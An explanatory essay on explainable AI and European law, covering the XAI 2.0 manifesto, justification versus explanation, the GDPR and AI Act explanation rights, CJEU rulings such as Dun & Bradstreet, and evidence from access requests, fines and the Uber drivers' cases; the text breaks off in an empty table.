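# Explainable AI and society: legal rights to explanation, access to tools, and accountability in practice

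## What the manifesto asks for, and why explanation may not be enough

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for explaining why an AI system produced an output. It is needed because machine learning often produces models so large and complex that even their developers cannot follow how an input led to a result. Developers use XAI mostly to find faults in their own models. Many lawyers and policymakers hope that XAI will also let people learn why a computer rejected their loan application, and that the lender will then have to answer for the decision.

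Two European Union laws give that hope a legal form. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems based on their risk, and classifies credit scoring as high-risk.

In the same year, nineteen researchers from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, which they call a manifesto (Longo, Brcic et al., 2024). It lists 28 open problems for the field in nine categories. Most are technical or psychological, such as how to explain large language models, how to test whether an explanation is any good, and how to fit it to its audience. The last category, on the effect of XAI on society, is short and ends by conceding that current XAI methods can address "only a tiny part of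 the problem" of unequal power between individuals and the companies that use AI. That passage draws heavily on the work of one of the nineteen, the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University.

### What an explanation contains

XAI researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. They also distinguish models that a trained reader can follow directly from models that need a separate method to explain them after training. For a person on the receiving end of a decision, two types of local explanation matter most, and a made-up bank will show how they work. The bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 10:

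score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros + years at current address − 3 × missed payments

An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment. The score is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, and the bank refuses the loan.

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, showing how much each one raised or lowered the result. It needs a reference to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank uses a reference applicant who earns €4,000, has lived at the same address for five years and has missed no payments.

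| Input | Applicant | Reference applicant | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (€ thousand) | 3 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 |
| Score | 5 | 13 | −8 |

The choice of reference matters a good deal. If we compare the same applicant with someone who has the same income and the same missed payment but seven years at the address (score 10), the whole gap of −5 comes from the address.

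A counterfactual explanation shows which change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Here, either an income of €5,500 or seven years at the address would have led to approval. A clean payment record alone would not, since it raises the score only to 8. Some counterfactuals are not useful to the applicant, because a person cannot add five years at an address by next month. Researchers use the term "actionable recourse" for changes a person could realistically make.

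Both explanations are exact because the formula is so short. For a large neural network, methods such as LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature attribution tools, generally give approximations, and these can mislead. But even an exact figure, like the −3 here, would not tell the applicant, who moved to the country two years ago, whether a bank may lawfully count years at an address or whether doing so is fair to recent migrants.

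### The three societal problems

The manifesto's societal category covers the originality of AI-generated work, the right to be forgotten, and the imbalance of power.

Originality became a problem once AI-generated pictures started winning art contests and AI-generated essays started evading plagiarism detectors. It is also unclear who owns an image that a model produced after learning from other people's images. Longo and colleagues propose rethinking authorship in both law and engineering, and marking generated content with hidden signals (watermarks). They also want XAI methods to identify the training examples that most influenced an output (training-data attribution).

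The right to be forgotten is a person's claim to have their data removed. A company can delete a row from a database, but a generative model has absorbed its training data, often hundreds of terabytes, into its parameters. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. The manifesto suggests retraining the model in small steps so that it avoids producing anything close to the forbidden data. It also suggests using XAI to show people which data relate to them and to audit the removal. In early 2024 these were research aims more than working remedies. Interest in unlearning was rising, but according to the manifesto it was unclear how to do it efficiently in a large generative model.

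On the imbalance of power, the authors grant that knowing a system's logic can help people react to it. But explanations are often hard to produce, and even a good one shows only how the system got from inputs to output. That path may contain no logical error and still break the law or treat someone unfairly. So the authors ask for contestability as well, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reviewed and corrected. They also want justification, meaning reasons why the decision is lawful and fair.

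The manifesto also qualifies its own additions. Understanding a decision, contesting it and demanding a justification are all individual reactions to a system that already exists. They will not repair the imbalance, which is structural. Some groups have no say in the design of the systems that make decisions about them, discrimination stays hidden, and companies do not have to account for it.

The category contains no proposal for wider access to XAI tools, such as free software that a refused applicant could use to probe the bank's model. The closest proposal is participative design, in which the people a system will affect help decide how to build it. In the passage on the right to be forgotten, the authors add that people should be able to verify that a generative model does not learn from them, but they propose no tool that a layperson could use to do this.

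### From explanation to justification

Malgieri had worked out much of the legal argument before the manifesto appeared. *"Just" Algorithms* (Malgieri, 2021) proposed that the controller (the GDPR's term for the organisation answerable for the use of personal data) should have to produce a justification statement proving, in practical terms, why its system is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful. Others had raised similar ideas. *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Moerel and Storm, 2018) asked whether the GDPR debate should be about information, explanation or justification. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that controllers must show that the correlations in their decision rules are meaningful and unbiased.

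Malgieri makes the argument most fully with the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). They begin with the problems of relying on informed individuals. Far too many companies process personal data for anyone with a job and a family to question them all, and people often have no real chance to refuse. For some deep-learning systems, such as those that diagnose COVID-19 from lung images, stating the specific reasons for one result may be close to impossible. An explanation that gives neither causes nor context may leave the person with no grounds to challenge the decision. In *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR* (2022), Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, including Malgieri, similarly concluded that explanations might not be an adequate safeguard and that regulators should consider adding impact assessments and justifications.

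What would a justification contain? An explanation describes, and it draws only on the system itself. For a justification, Malgieri and Pasquale require two things, a norm from outside the system and proof that the decision meets it. They take their norm from the data protection principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Applied to the loan, those principles turn into rather concrete demands on the bank:

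- Lawfulness: on what legal ground does the bank let software decide alone?
- Fairness: does the formula disadvantage recent migrants, or exploit the weak position of people who need credit?
- Purpose limitation: did the bank collect address histories in order to judge creditworthiness, or for something else?
- Data minimisation: does it need them at all?
- Accuracy: did the applicant really miss that payment, and does the score predict who repays?
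- Storage limitation: is the missed payment so old that it should no longer count?

The list also includes security, transparency and accountability. Malgieri and Pasquale draw their boldest conclusion from accountability. They argue that because the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, the law should treat automated decisions as illegal by default until the controller has justified them. Not every lawyer will agree. A duty to be able to show compliance on request is weaker than a presumption of guilt and does not obviously imply one.

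Much of the material for such a statement should already exist, because the GDPR requires controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in ways that put people's rights at high risk. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, see this assessment as a link between the law's two approaches to algorithms. The first is individual rights, which aim to make a system understandable to the person invoking them, a quality Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé had called "legibility". The second is systemic oversight, which applies expertise to the system as a whole. Kaminski and Malgieri want controllers to use the assessment to produce layered explanations for the public. A 2020 conference version, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, describes layers covering general information about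 the algorithm, group-level explanations, and legal justification.

In the general layer, the invented bank would disclose the three inputs and the threshold. In the group layer, it would compare approval rates for recent migrants with those for everyone else, which the refused applicant could not work out from a single letter. In the legal layer, it would defend its use of the address. Kaminski and Malgieri see the whole as a circular process, not a one-off document. The weak point is that the controller assesses itself.

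### Justification before deployment

That weak point is one reason to involve a public authority. Malgieri and Pasquale propose a licensing regime under which a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider has shown that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They argue that for large companies, small fines after the event are just a cost of doing business. Under licensing, regulators would no longer have to chase companies with far more money and staff than they have, and licence fees could help pay for the work.

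Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that late enforcement can itself do harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against two chatbots that many people already relied on, ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they say the bans caused many users emotional distress. A check before launch would have spared the regulator from choosing between causing that distress and leaving harmful systems in use.

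A licence can also permit one use of a technique and forbid another. Researchers found that people who searched the web for information on Parkinson's disease had shown tremors in their mouse movements months earlier, too slight for a human observer to notice. Malgieri and Pasquale would license a health care provider to infer the disease from these tremors for early diagnosis, but forbid any company from doing so if it intended to use the result to discriminate.

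They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, and called it a "timid" version of their own idea. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to assess whether the systems complied with the law before selling them. But the assessment covered too few systems and left out fairness and data protection. Its documentation also stayed confidential, so the people affected could not use it to contest anything.

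They answer some objections better than others. They would give small firms lighter duties but not exempt them, because a start-up that scores students can do great damage. They propose audits and renewals to stop companies from letting standards slip once they have a licence. They concede that Europe's technical standards organisations, which would help run the system, lack expertise in civil rights, and reply that these organisations would have to grow into the role, which is only a hope. They also cite precedents, including the prior authorisation that French and Italian law once required for some sensitive uses of data. These make licensing look legally feasible, but they don't report whether prior authorisation prevented harm, so it remains unclear whether licensing works.

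### "Justifiable" AI in credit scoring

The most recent statement of the case, Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), concerns consumer lending. Despite the title, Górski wants applicants to receive reasons. He objects to giving them the output of methods built for developers, which he calls a "regulatory fiction" because the lender complies on paper while the consumer learns nothing usable. He cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers saw text where the fragments that had most influenced an AI classifier were marked. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings, and tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike anything they normally work with. These studies involved professionals looking at legal material, not borrowers reading a refusal, so extending the findings to credit scoring is an inference, though a plausible one.

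Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a court's judgment to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not a record of the judge's brain activity. A court that relies on an expert witness also may not simply write that the expert has decided. Górski argues that a bank that relies on a credit-scoring system should meet the same standard. It should set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the customer and the supervisory authority can follow. He also adopts a list of what to explain from guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses: which categories of data the lender used, why they are pertinent, how it built the profile,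 why the profile is relevant, and how it used the profile for the decision. He thinks formulas and numerical weights are of no use to the customer.

### Can anyone check a justification without an explanation?

Suppose the bank now tells its refused applicant that the refusal was justified because lenders may lawfully consider payment history and the applicant has missed a payment. Both premises are true, but the missed payment did not decide the case. Without it, the score would have been 8 and the bank would still have refused. Only someone who knows the formula, or who can rerun the model with one input changed, can find this out. A critic of Malgieri and Górski could fairly say that nobody can check a justification without knowing how the decision was made.

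The criticism has some force against Górski. His comparison with a judge overlooks that a judge's reasons are valuable because an appeal court can check them against the evidence in the file and may overturn the judgment if they fail, whereas a loan applicant has no file. The comparison also fits poorly with his own observation that banks tend to prefer simpler models, since many customers could use a short formula. The problem is clearer in his closing suggestion that large language models could write the justifications, using the output of XAI methods and a layer of logical rules to help guard against invented facts. Even with that output, such a letter could read convincingly regardless of what the scoring model had actually done.

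Malgieri and Pasquale have a stronger position because they never offered justification as a substitute for explanation. They state that explanations and justifications "are not alternative elements". Transparency is one of the principles that the controller must prove it has met, so in their view an explanation is part of that proof.

How large a part depends on the norm in question. An auditor can use the list of inputs and the record of approvals to examine whether the bank needs address histories, and whether it turns down recent migrants more often than other people with similar finances, without reconstructing any individual decision. But the critic is right when the question is whether a wrong entry changed the decision in one particular case.

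Even then, the explanation has to be true. Longo and colleagues warn elsewhere in the manifesto that the field has no clear criteria for when an explanation is false, and that an employer could discriminate against job applicants while giving explanations just plausible enough to avoid detection. A justification based on such an explanation is faulty too. Malgieri and Pasquale also cite research in which justification changed users' attitudes towards a system more than other types of explanation did. They count this in favour of justification, but it could equally count against it, because a letter that persuades people to accept a refusal makes the bank less accountable if nobody can verify what it says.

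So somebody with access to the system has to do the checking, and somebody has to decide what counts as fair. For the second task, the manifesto calls on companies to assess a system's impact together with the people it will affect, and to include vulnerable groups in decisions that involve values. People could take part individually, in groups or through representatives. Before the bank refused anyone, recent migrants could have told it how counting years at an address would affect them.

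The manifesto reports no trial of this, and it doesn't settle the hard questions of who chooses the representatives and whether the company has to change its design when they object. The two models it names, environmental impact assessment and workers' participation in business decisions, differ on the second question. People who comment on an environmental assessment usually get only a hearing, whereas works councils in some countries, including Germany, can block certain management decisions.

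## What European law says must be explained

For almost nine years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives a refused loan applicant any right to an explanation. The EU's highest court settled most of that dispute in February 2025. By then the EU had also created explanation rights in the AI Act and a directive on consumer credit, though much of the AI Act will not apply until the end of 2027 or later.

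### The provisions in dispute

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to inform people around the time it obtains their personal data. Article 15 lets people ask for information at any later point, through an access request. Under all three articles, a controller that makes automated decisions must disclose that it does so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

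Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must still offer safeguards. Under Article 22(3), these must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

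That list does not include an explanation. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that precede the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot create an obligation on its own.

### The argument over whether a right exists

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman opened the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They argued that the law requires meaningful information about the logic, and that providing this for a trained model means putting its workings into human terms. They concluded that a controller must, at a minimum, be able to show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for example which ones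 count most, or whether belonging to a minority lowers an applicant's chances.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a controller can do beforehand, and explaining a specific decision, which it can do only afterwards. The invented bank could publish its three inputs and its threshold before anyone applied. Only after the refusal could it tell the applicant why a score of 5 fell short. Wachter and her co-authors then went through the provisions and found no duty to give the second kind of account:

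- Article 22(3) omits explanation. The European Parliament had proposed including it in the binding text and the final version has it only in the recital, so the omission looks deliberate.
- Articles 13 and 14 take effect when the controller obtains the data. No decision exists yet, so the information can only concern the system.
- People can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same, and "envisaged consequences" looks to the future.

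Wachter and her co-authors concluded that the GDPR contained only a right to be informed about the automated decision-making system, and that trade secrets could limit even this right. Under earlier data protection law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that the credit agency SCHUFA could keep the weights in its scoring formula secret. They considered the GDPR's limited right a flaw in the law and recommended correcting it.

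Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles made two objections in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). First, they argued that the information must be meaningful to the affected person, who usually has no technical training. It should help that person exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision, and a general description of a system often won't. Second, they argued that the distinction between system and decision doesn't hold, because a model normally gives the same output for the same input. Anyone with a complete account of the system and the applicant's data can therefore work out the decision. This is clearly true of the bank's formula. It helps much less with a large neural network, where a complete account would run to millions of numbers, so the first objection is stronger.

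Malgieri and Comandé reached a similar result by reading the provisions together. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), they pointed out that Article 12 requires information to be intelligible. They added that people can invoke Article 15 after a decision has been made, so the same words can cover more there than in Articles 13 and 14. They argued that both the data and the algorithm should be legible. They also wanted Article 22 to cover decisions in which an employee merely signs off on the computer's result, since a company could otherwise avoid the article by adding a signature.

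Wachter and Mittelstadt then tried a way around the dispute. With Chris Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), they proposed that companies volunteer counterfactual explanations, which can help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better result next time. The company would not have to reveal the model. For a model *f*, a person's data *x* and a desired output *y′*, a computer searches for the altered data *x′* that minimise

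λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and raising λ increases that penalty. The second measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Someone has to choose that measure, and one of their suggestions was to divide each change by how much the input typically varies between people. The refused applicant needed either €2,500 more a month or five more years at the same address. If incomes typically vary by €1,000 and address histories by four years, the changes come to 2.5 and 1.25 units. The method would therefore select the address change, which would require the applicant to wait five years. A different measure of distance could lead to the income change instead.

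### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender decided. The Court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, performs or ends a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would owe an explanation but lack the information to give one, while the agency would have the information but owe no explanation.

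The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B invoked trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". After the judgment it told her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, responsible for enforcement, decided that D&B had already done enough.

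CK challenged that decision before a Vienna court. There were signs that D&B's information was false, since the score it had sent her indicated very good credit. The court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

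The CJEU found that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, which rules out the view that the GDPR covers only general information about a system. Like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and that they cannot properly contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. It used Recital 71 to support this reading.

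The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. This duty applies even when the model is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The invented bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived at the same address for seven years.

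The CJEU held that if a controller considers part of the information a trade secret, or would have to reveal other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

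### A right to an accurate explanation?

Some critics think CK won very little. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The controller produces and selects the explanation, and it has an interest in avoiding blame. For some complex models, nobody can reliably produce a faithful explanation, and different methods may contradict one another. Without the technical details, outsiders can hardly check what the company tells them. Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade secrets procedure to stall, because authorities and courts are already overloaded.

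This overstates the law. The Court required an account of what the controller did, and it held that D&B must explain why the result it had sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal. A false explanation therefore breaches the GDPR. The Court also held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation by itself, but it did not forbid anyone to disclose a formula.

Metikoš's argument is much stronger on proof. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal for a list of comparable scores. It noted that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, and it left authorities and courts to weigh secrets and other people's data. So CK can check whether D&B has her correct date of birth, but she may need an authority or court to check whether the formula treats it as D&B says. If the invented bank blamed the missed payment, which did not determine its decision, it would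 break the law, but the applicant would probably never know.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the bank buys its scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person.

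| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions on its accuracy, limits and oversight |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer of a system in a use listed in Annex III | Affected person | Notice that the deployer uses the system to make decisions about people or to assist in making them |
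| Article 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Users, people exposed to the system, the public | Disclosure that someone is dealing with an AI system or seeing certain AI-generated content |
| Article 86 | Deployer of a system in most Annex III uses | Affected person | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Annex III lists the Act's high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. Article 13 matters to the applicant indirectly, because the bank cannot explain a system that it does not understand. The instructions required by Article 13 must describe any system features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require every system to have such features. Article 50 covers uses including chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. It requires that people be told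 AI is involved, but it does not require an explanation of a refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to the GDPR right. According to the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

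Article 86 is wider than the GDPR right in one respect, because it also covers decisions taken by a human. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and then refuses the loan, the decision is not solely automated. The applicant then has no right to an explanation under the GDPR, unless the officer drew strongly on the score, but could have one under Article 86. That explanation must also cover the main elements of the whole decision, which should include the officer's part in it.

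Article 86 is narrower in other respects than the GDPR right, which applies in any sector. It covers only the listed uses, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also binds only a deployer that takes the decision. When a credit agency runs the model and a phone company acts on the score, each might argue that it is not that deployer, which would reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in SCHUFA.

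Metikoš hopes courts will use Article 86 to go further than the GDPR, for example by requiring companies to use models simple enough to explain faithfully and to give critical outsiders access. He admits that this would take a radically different interpretation of the law. Article 86 does not mention the choice of model or access for third parties, so its wording gives courts little support for such requirements.

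A Bulgarian case shows how far some judges might want the right to explanation to extend. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 17 questions that a Sofia court sent the CJEU in November 2024 about a mobile operator's automatically generated invoices. The court asked whether consumers have a right under Article 86 to know what algorithm calculates their bills, and whether a court may demand the source code. The case is an awkward test of Article 86 because the article did not yet apply when the court sent its questions, and phone billing is not on the high-risk list.

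### The separate right for borrowers

For many loans, a more specific law, Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, now matters more than Article 86. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It lets consumers demand human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers may also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

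This right applies whenever automated processing is involved, so there is no need to argue about whether the decision was solely automated. The same provision covers both the explanation and the request for a review, which makes the decision easier to contest, although the lender that refused the loan carries out the review. The right takes effect through each country's national law. It generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and not mortgages, and it does not cover an ordinary phone subscription like CK's.

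### Where the law stands in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. The delay covers the Act's classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 13 and 26. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial.

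The legislators neither amended nor postponed Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so it appears that people have been able to use it since 2 August 2026. But a deployer has two fairly good arguments against this. The provision that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk is among those postponed, so arguably no such system is legally high-risk yet. Also, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this exempts practically every scoring system now in use, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

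An applicant could answer that the grace period is meant to give providers time to prepare and to spare unchanged systems new requirements and certification, according to the European Parliament and Council's recitals. Telling a refused applicant what role the system played doesn't require redesigning or certifying it. Until a court chooses between these readings, the GDPR and the consumer credit right are safer grounds for a request. Applicants may also have no authority to complain to. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the think tank FPF reported in the summer of 2026 that several countries had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

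The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to both provisions on which the CJEU based the right to an explanation. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* describes a wider power to refuse an access request, or charge for it, when someone abuses their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect a rejected applicant seeking evidence for a discrimination claim. EU data protection regulators welcomed a clearer definition of abuse, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard they want it to depend on abusive intent, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights.

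The Commission would also change Article 22 from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a company could then call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The applicant could no longer argue, as they can now, that the bank does not need software to decide alone because loan officers could do the job.

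Member states seem to have resisted this part. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, and talks with the European Parliament come next. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Articles 15 and 22 remain in force as the CJEU has interpreted them.

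## What people receive when they ask for an explanation

Researchers have checked how companies honour these rights mainly by sending them access requests and reading the replies. In the first half of 2017, about a year before the GDPR applied, Ausloos and Dewitte contacted around 60 online services for *Shattering one-way mirrors* and concluded that the companies generally did not deal with requests adequately. Many seemed unaware of their duties, badly organised or unwilling to comply. The rules also differed between countries. Belgium, for example, required a signed and dated request and gave companies 45 days to answer.

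The GDPR replaced most of these national rules with a single set, so the 2017 figures are out of date. They also cover access to personal data in general, and a company can hand over a customer's data without explaining any decision it made using that data. Later studies suggest that explanations were harder to get than the data.

### Replies about automated decisions

For *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) recruited one customer from each of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer asked their insurer how it had set their premium and said it could answer with formulas or in words. The insurers covered 90–95% of the Swedish market but less than half of the Dutch and Polish markets, and the researchers chose the five countries because they worked there.

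The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the replies. In their earlier study, which covered only Swedish insurers, they considered no company's answer complete. Sørum and Presthus, whom they cite, approached 15 consumer companies, none of which explained its algorithms or automated decisions.

It is harder to say how many of these companies broke the law. In the Swedish study, the only clear breach was one late reply. An insurer could argue that it has no duty to explain the logic behind the price of a home policy because the price has no legal or similarly significant effect. Dexe and colleagues add that differences between the GDPR's language versions could lead companies to interpret the duty differently.

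Complicated models were probably not the main obstacle. In interviews from about the same time, Swedish insurers expected AI to become valuable but did not yet use it much. Dexe and colleagues therefore thought that XAI research was mostly irrelevant to these requests. If they were right, the insurers were giving incomplete accounts of pricing rules that their own staff could understand.

For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) sent a 14-question survey to the data protection authorities of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway between December 2020 and July 2021, and 21 of the 30 replied. They also interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. They listed types of information that a person might want about a decision's logic and consequences, and asked which ones companies should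 provide and which they did provide. The respondents thought that companies should provide most of them, but said that companies provided most of them rarely or never.

What people received depended heavily on the company's willingness to cooperate. Companies often invoked trade secrets to block or restrict requests, although under Recital 63 of the GDPR such concerns should not lead them to withhold all information. Custers and Heijne did not interview any companies, and regulators and privacy organisations hear mostly from dissatisfied people. Their "rarely or never" is therefore an informed impression rather than a measured rate, but it agrees with the replies the insurance customers received.

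All of this research predates the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which requires a company that claims trade secrecy to show the disputed material to an authority or a court. A refusal that worked in 2021 should now be harder to sustain, at least if the person who asked for the explanation complains.

### Fines over refused credit cards

Some people complain, and a few of their cases end in fines. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had rejected a man's online credit card application. He had a high regular income and a good credit score, so he asked for the reasons. The bank sent him general information about scoring but would not say why it considered him a poor risk. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly answering several customers with good credit who asked why software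 had turned them down.

Both authorities fined the companies for failing to explain a refusal properly. Neither objected to the use of software to decide on credit cards, and either company could have avoided the fine by giving proper reasons for the same decision. The customers gained little from the penalties, since a fine goes to the state and does not reopen an application. Later applicants may have gained more, because both companies cooperated with the authorities and changed their procedures.

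A company can also obstruct people before they receive any answer. In 2020, the Dutch authority fined an organisation €830,000 for charging people relatively high fees for access to their data, according to Custers and Heijne.

We can't infer from such cases how often companies fail to explain their decisions. People complain when they suspect that something is wrong, know where to send a complaint and have the patience to continue. The Berlin applicant had unusually good grounds for suspicion, but someone with a middling income and one missed payment might have accepted the same refusal without asking. People have no reason to complain about a good explanation, or about a false one that convinces them. Authorities then choose which complaints to pursue with the staff they have, so a country with few fines may have honest companies or a weak regulator.

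### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest body of evidence concerns Uber, whose software matches drivers with passengers, sets pay and can lock drivers out of their accounts. In 2020 a British drivers' union, the ADCU, brought a complaint in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Fortune (2020) quoted the union's claim that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers with labels such as "negative attitude". The union also said it had worked with hundreds of drivers on data requests for years, but that Uber always blocked the process and refused to deal with them collectively. Uber replied that its privacy team worked hard to provide data.

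The Amsterdam District Court decided two cases against Uber and one against its competitor Ola in March 2021. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) described the rulings as the first time a court had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. The drivers were only partly successful. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, Uber had to disclose the data behind its fraud allegations and data on individual ratings. But the court found that Uber's employees played a meaningful part in detecting fraud, so the additional protections for automated decisions did not apply.

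The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reconsidered the disputes in three judgments of 4 April 2023 (see the commentary by Metikoš, 2023) and took a stricter view of human involvement. For several drivers, it found that the employees' role had been little more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain the deactivations. The two courts disagreed about what Uber's employees had done before an account was closed, which the drivers could hardly have established themselves because only Uber knew.

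Disputes over the right to an explanation are common. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The parties disagreed about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos argue that Article 86 of the AI Act leaves many of the same questions open.

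French drivers took a different route, through the regulators. The digital rights group PersonalData.io helped them seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a collective complaint for 171 of them with the French authority, CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. As CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts, this one complaint led to three Dutch fines:

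| Date | Fine | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
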